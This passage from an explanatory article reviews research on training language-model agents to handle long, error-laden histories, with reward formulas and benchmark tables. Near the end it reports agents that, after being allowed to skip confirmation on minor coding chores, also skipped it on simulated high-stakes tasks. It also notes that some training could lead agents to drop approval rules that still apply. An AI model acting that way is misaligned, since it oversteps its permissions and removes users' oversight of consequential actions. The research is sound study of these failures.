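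2. The original model worked through the start of each sequence until its history passed about 100,000 tokens. The researchers saved the history, files and phone at that point. This part stayed frozen, meaning that training did not adjust the responses in it.
3. From each saved state, the model attempted the next six tasks eight separate times, with no reset between tasks.
4. A program scored every task, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

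Only about a quarter of the tasks in the frozen histories had succeeded, so the model trained with a past that contained many mistakes. Some histories also included compaction summaries.

Each task first receives a score of its own:

r = 0.85y + 0.15F

Here y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. F gives partial credit for actions that change something, such as sending a message:

F = 5pq / (4p + q)

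Here q is the share of required actions that the agent took, and p is the number of correct actions divided by the total of correct and harmful extra actions. An agent that takes three of four required actions and one harmful extra action has p = q = 0.75, so F is also 0.75. If the task fails, r is 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 0.11.

The reward used in training also depends on what happens later:

R = 0.85r + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

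For the sixth task, R equals r. Suppose an agent completes the first task perfectly but leaves a contacts script that misses some records, and the later tasks average 0.2. The first task's reward is then 0.88. If a complete script raises the later average to 0.8, the reward is 0.97. Sacrificing the first task to help the others would lower its reward, because a failed task can earn at most 0.28.

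### What sequential training changed

Over three passes through the data, the average task score rose by 91% with sequential training and by 3% when the model practised the same tasks in isolation. These percentages exaggerate the advantage of sequential training, because the long history had lowered its starting score. The sequential score rose from 0.232 to 0.443, still below the 0.537 at which isolated training began. Much of what the model learned was how to recover performance it had lost because of the long history.

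The table shows average success on new tasks. The training included no coding tasks, and the coding test also used a different harness.

| Training | Finding information, persistent | Taking actions, persistent | Coding, fresh | Coding, persistent | Coding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.4% | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 points |
| Isolated tasks | 87.9% | 82.1% | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 points |
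| One task after a long history | 92.1% | 85.1% | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 points |
| Six tasks without a long history | 90.1% | 85.1% | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 points |
| Six tasks after a long history | 92.5% | 86.3% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 points |

Isolated training did not improve results in persistent coding sessions, but the full method removed most of the gap and improved results in all 11 software projects. Most of that gain came from the long history. Adding the six-task sequences raised coding success by 0.7 points, well within the uncertainty, but cut the agent's output by 41%. Rewarding the agent for later tasks may have helped a little. Persistent coding success was 39.1% without that part of the reward, though the confidence intervals overlap.

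The model may have learned from the long histories which parts of its past to trust, or it may just have become better at working with a lot of text. The results don't show which, but replacing the frozen histories with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

Froger and colleagues argue that the training restored checking. In persistent coding sessions, the trained agent spent 2.7 turns per task mainly on testing, compared with about 1.1 for the original model and the one trained on isolated tasks. But it also took about twice as many turns overall (45, compared with 20 to 22), so testing still made up only 5% to 6% of its work. The training seems to have restored effort in general, including testing. The agent also remained less consistent in persistent sessions, where it solved 28.8% of coding tasks in all three runs, than in fresh sessions, where it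 solved 41.0%.

A model could do well on these tests by ignoring its past, since each task can be solved alone. MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on earlier sessions, is a better test of whether the model can still use its past. Sequential training improved progress in all four of the benchmark's subject areas. Success on physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, while isolated training lowered it to 25%. Froger and colleagues did not run this benchmark on the model trained on one task after a long history, so the gains may not come from training on sequences.

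The method has been tried on only one model, and it takes more computing than isolated training. The run took about 25,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 15,000 for isolated training, and only 9,600 of its 27,000 tasks directly trained the model. The high failure rate in the frozen histories could also train a model to rely too little on a more reliable past. That did not obviously happen on the phone tests, where the agent did well even though most of its earlier tasks had succeeded.

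### Using single-message answers as anchors

A second method addresses conversations in which a user reveals or corrects details over several messages. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected conversations in which a model failed at a problem it usually solved when given all the information at once. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they attributed 70% to 90% of these failures to the model's earlier replies. The final reply was about as similar to the previous one in successful conversations as in failed ones.

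Their training uses the model's single-message behaviour as an "anchor". For each final reply, the reward is:

R = V + A/8

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if it had received all the correct details in one message. It is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. For a three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, A is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71. The reward is 1.09 if the reply is correct and 0.09 if it is wrong.

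Chen and colleagues trained small models on 500 to 600 conversations about school maths problems. In the correction test, the user began with wrong values and then corrected them one at a time.

| Model | Maths, details revealed gradually | Maths, values corrected | Code, details revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% → 72% | 60% → 75% | 22% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 86% | 67% → 82% | 31% → 35% |
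| Qwen3-4B | 77% → 90% | 81% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47% → 65% | 59% → 64% | 14% → 21% |

The anchor explains only part of these gains. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the models scored 4 to 8 points lower on gradual maths, but their scores on corrections ranged from 2 points lower to 1 point higher. Most of the improvement on corrections therefore seems to come from practice with conversations that had gone wrong. Training the models to imitate correct answers was less reliable and made three of the four models worse at handling corrections.

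### Preferring actions from a shorter history

Wan and colleagues found that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier replies, and designed a remedy that needs no score from the environment. At the same point in a task, they had the model generate one action from the last six rounds and another from a much longer history. If the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the action from the shorter history. They collected 1,000 such pairs from each of eight environments and tested the trained models in the same environments.

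Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.4 to 59.0 when the model kept its full history, and from 68.9 to 72.5 when the harness cleared all but the latest round each time the history reached 12 rounds. Llama-3.1-8B's score hardly changed, going from 48.3 to 47.9 with its full history and from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing. Clearing the history without any training had raised Qwen3-8B's score by 14.5 points, so the harness mattered more than the training for these tasks.

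Showing an agent only its recent history may not be enough to free it from a bad start. In a maze experiment, Wan and colleagues started agents from the same position with a history of either four useful moves or four back-and-forth moves. After the back-and-forth start, agents that saw only the latest six rounds scored 3.1. The original four moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agents had added similar moves of their own. With periodic clearing of the history, the score was 32.8. The experiment compared ways of trimming the history and did not test whether the training helps an agent escape a bad start.

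### Does training lower hysteresis?

Training can make an agent succeed more often without making it less hysteretic. Suppose an agent scores 90 with no disruption, 50 during one and 60 afterwards. Its hysteresis ratio is (60 − 90) / (50 − 90) = 0.75. If training raises those scores to 95, 75 and 80, the ratio is still 0.75.

The gap Froger and colleagues measured is not a hysteresis ratio, because they did not apply a condition and then withdraw it. They report that the trained agent used scripts to gather fresh evidence instead of trusting old context, which is encouraging but only an observation from its records. To test this directly, researchers could let an agent write a working contacts script, enlarge the contact list until the script misses some people, and compare the trained and original models on the next task.

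The correction test in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* comes closer. Qwen2.5-7B's scores imply that it solves about 88% of the maths problems from a single message. Assuming it would solve none before the wrong values were corrected, its ratio before training was (67 − 88) / (0 − 88) = 0.24. After training, the implied single-message score is about 86%, and the ratio falls to about 0.05. This rough estimate suggests that training reduced hysteresis, at least when a user states the correction plainly. Some of the original loss may have come from having any conversation history, which the single-message condition lacked.

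Liu and colleagues tested a remedy that swaps the task during training while keeping the history fixed. They compared how well the model predicted a recorded response under its original task and under a similar one, and penalized the model if the task made less difference to its predictions than it had before training. Qwen3-8B repeated the old, unsuitable action less often than after ordinary training, and its average success on new types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Replacing the original task with a random one gave little or no benefit, perhaps because the recorded response was already implausible for an unrelated task.

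### Ignoring instructions that still apply

The theatre's manager might withdraw Monday's instruction to use the spreadsheet but still expect the agent to get approval before emailing anyone. The two instructions are the same age, so a model that simply gives less weight to old text could drop the wrong one.

Wan and colleagues' method carries this risk most directly. If the approval rule appeared 20 rounds ago, the model would generate the action from the short history without seeing the rule, and training would favour that action even if it broke the rule. The anchor method is safer in this respect because the single message includes everything the user said and leaves out only the model's replies. After training with the anchor method, final replies still closely resembled earlier ones in good conversations, but less so in bad ones. Three of the four models also became better at summarizing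 long material spread over several messages, and the fourth barely changed.

Sequential training falls between the two. Its reward would penalize an agent for ignoring useful history, but none of its tasks depended on an instruction from an earlier task, so an agent could have treated every old instruction as expired without being penalized. *Connect the Dots (2026)*, which also trains models over sequences of tasks, recommends environments that give agents a reason to update what they know and carry it forward.

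Training can overshoot in other ways. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues first taught models to wait for missing details, but the models then tended to wait too long. A second training stage, which matched their final answers to the ones they gave when the task came in a single message, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55.6% to 71.7%.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is ignoring its history or copying it. *STAPO* (2026) describes a small Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning, that looked at a CD twice in a row. The paper attributes this to neglect of the history, but an agent that copied its history too closely would also repeat its last action.

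Some errors come from applying a valid instruction too widely. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that agents whose users had asked them to skip confirmation on minor coding chores also skipped it on simulated high-stakes tasks. Forgetting the request would protect the high-stakes tasks but annoy the user during the chores, so the agent has to remember which tasks the request covered.

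A fair test of any of these methods would need two kinds of session. In one, the manager withdraws an old instruction, and the agent should stop following it. In the other, an equally old instruction still applies, and the agent should keep following it through many unrelated tasks. Without the second kind, an agent could pass the test by ignoring everything old.
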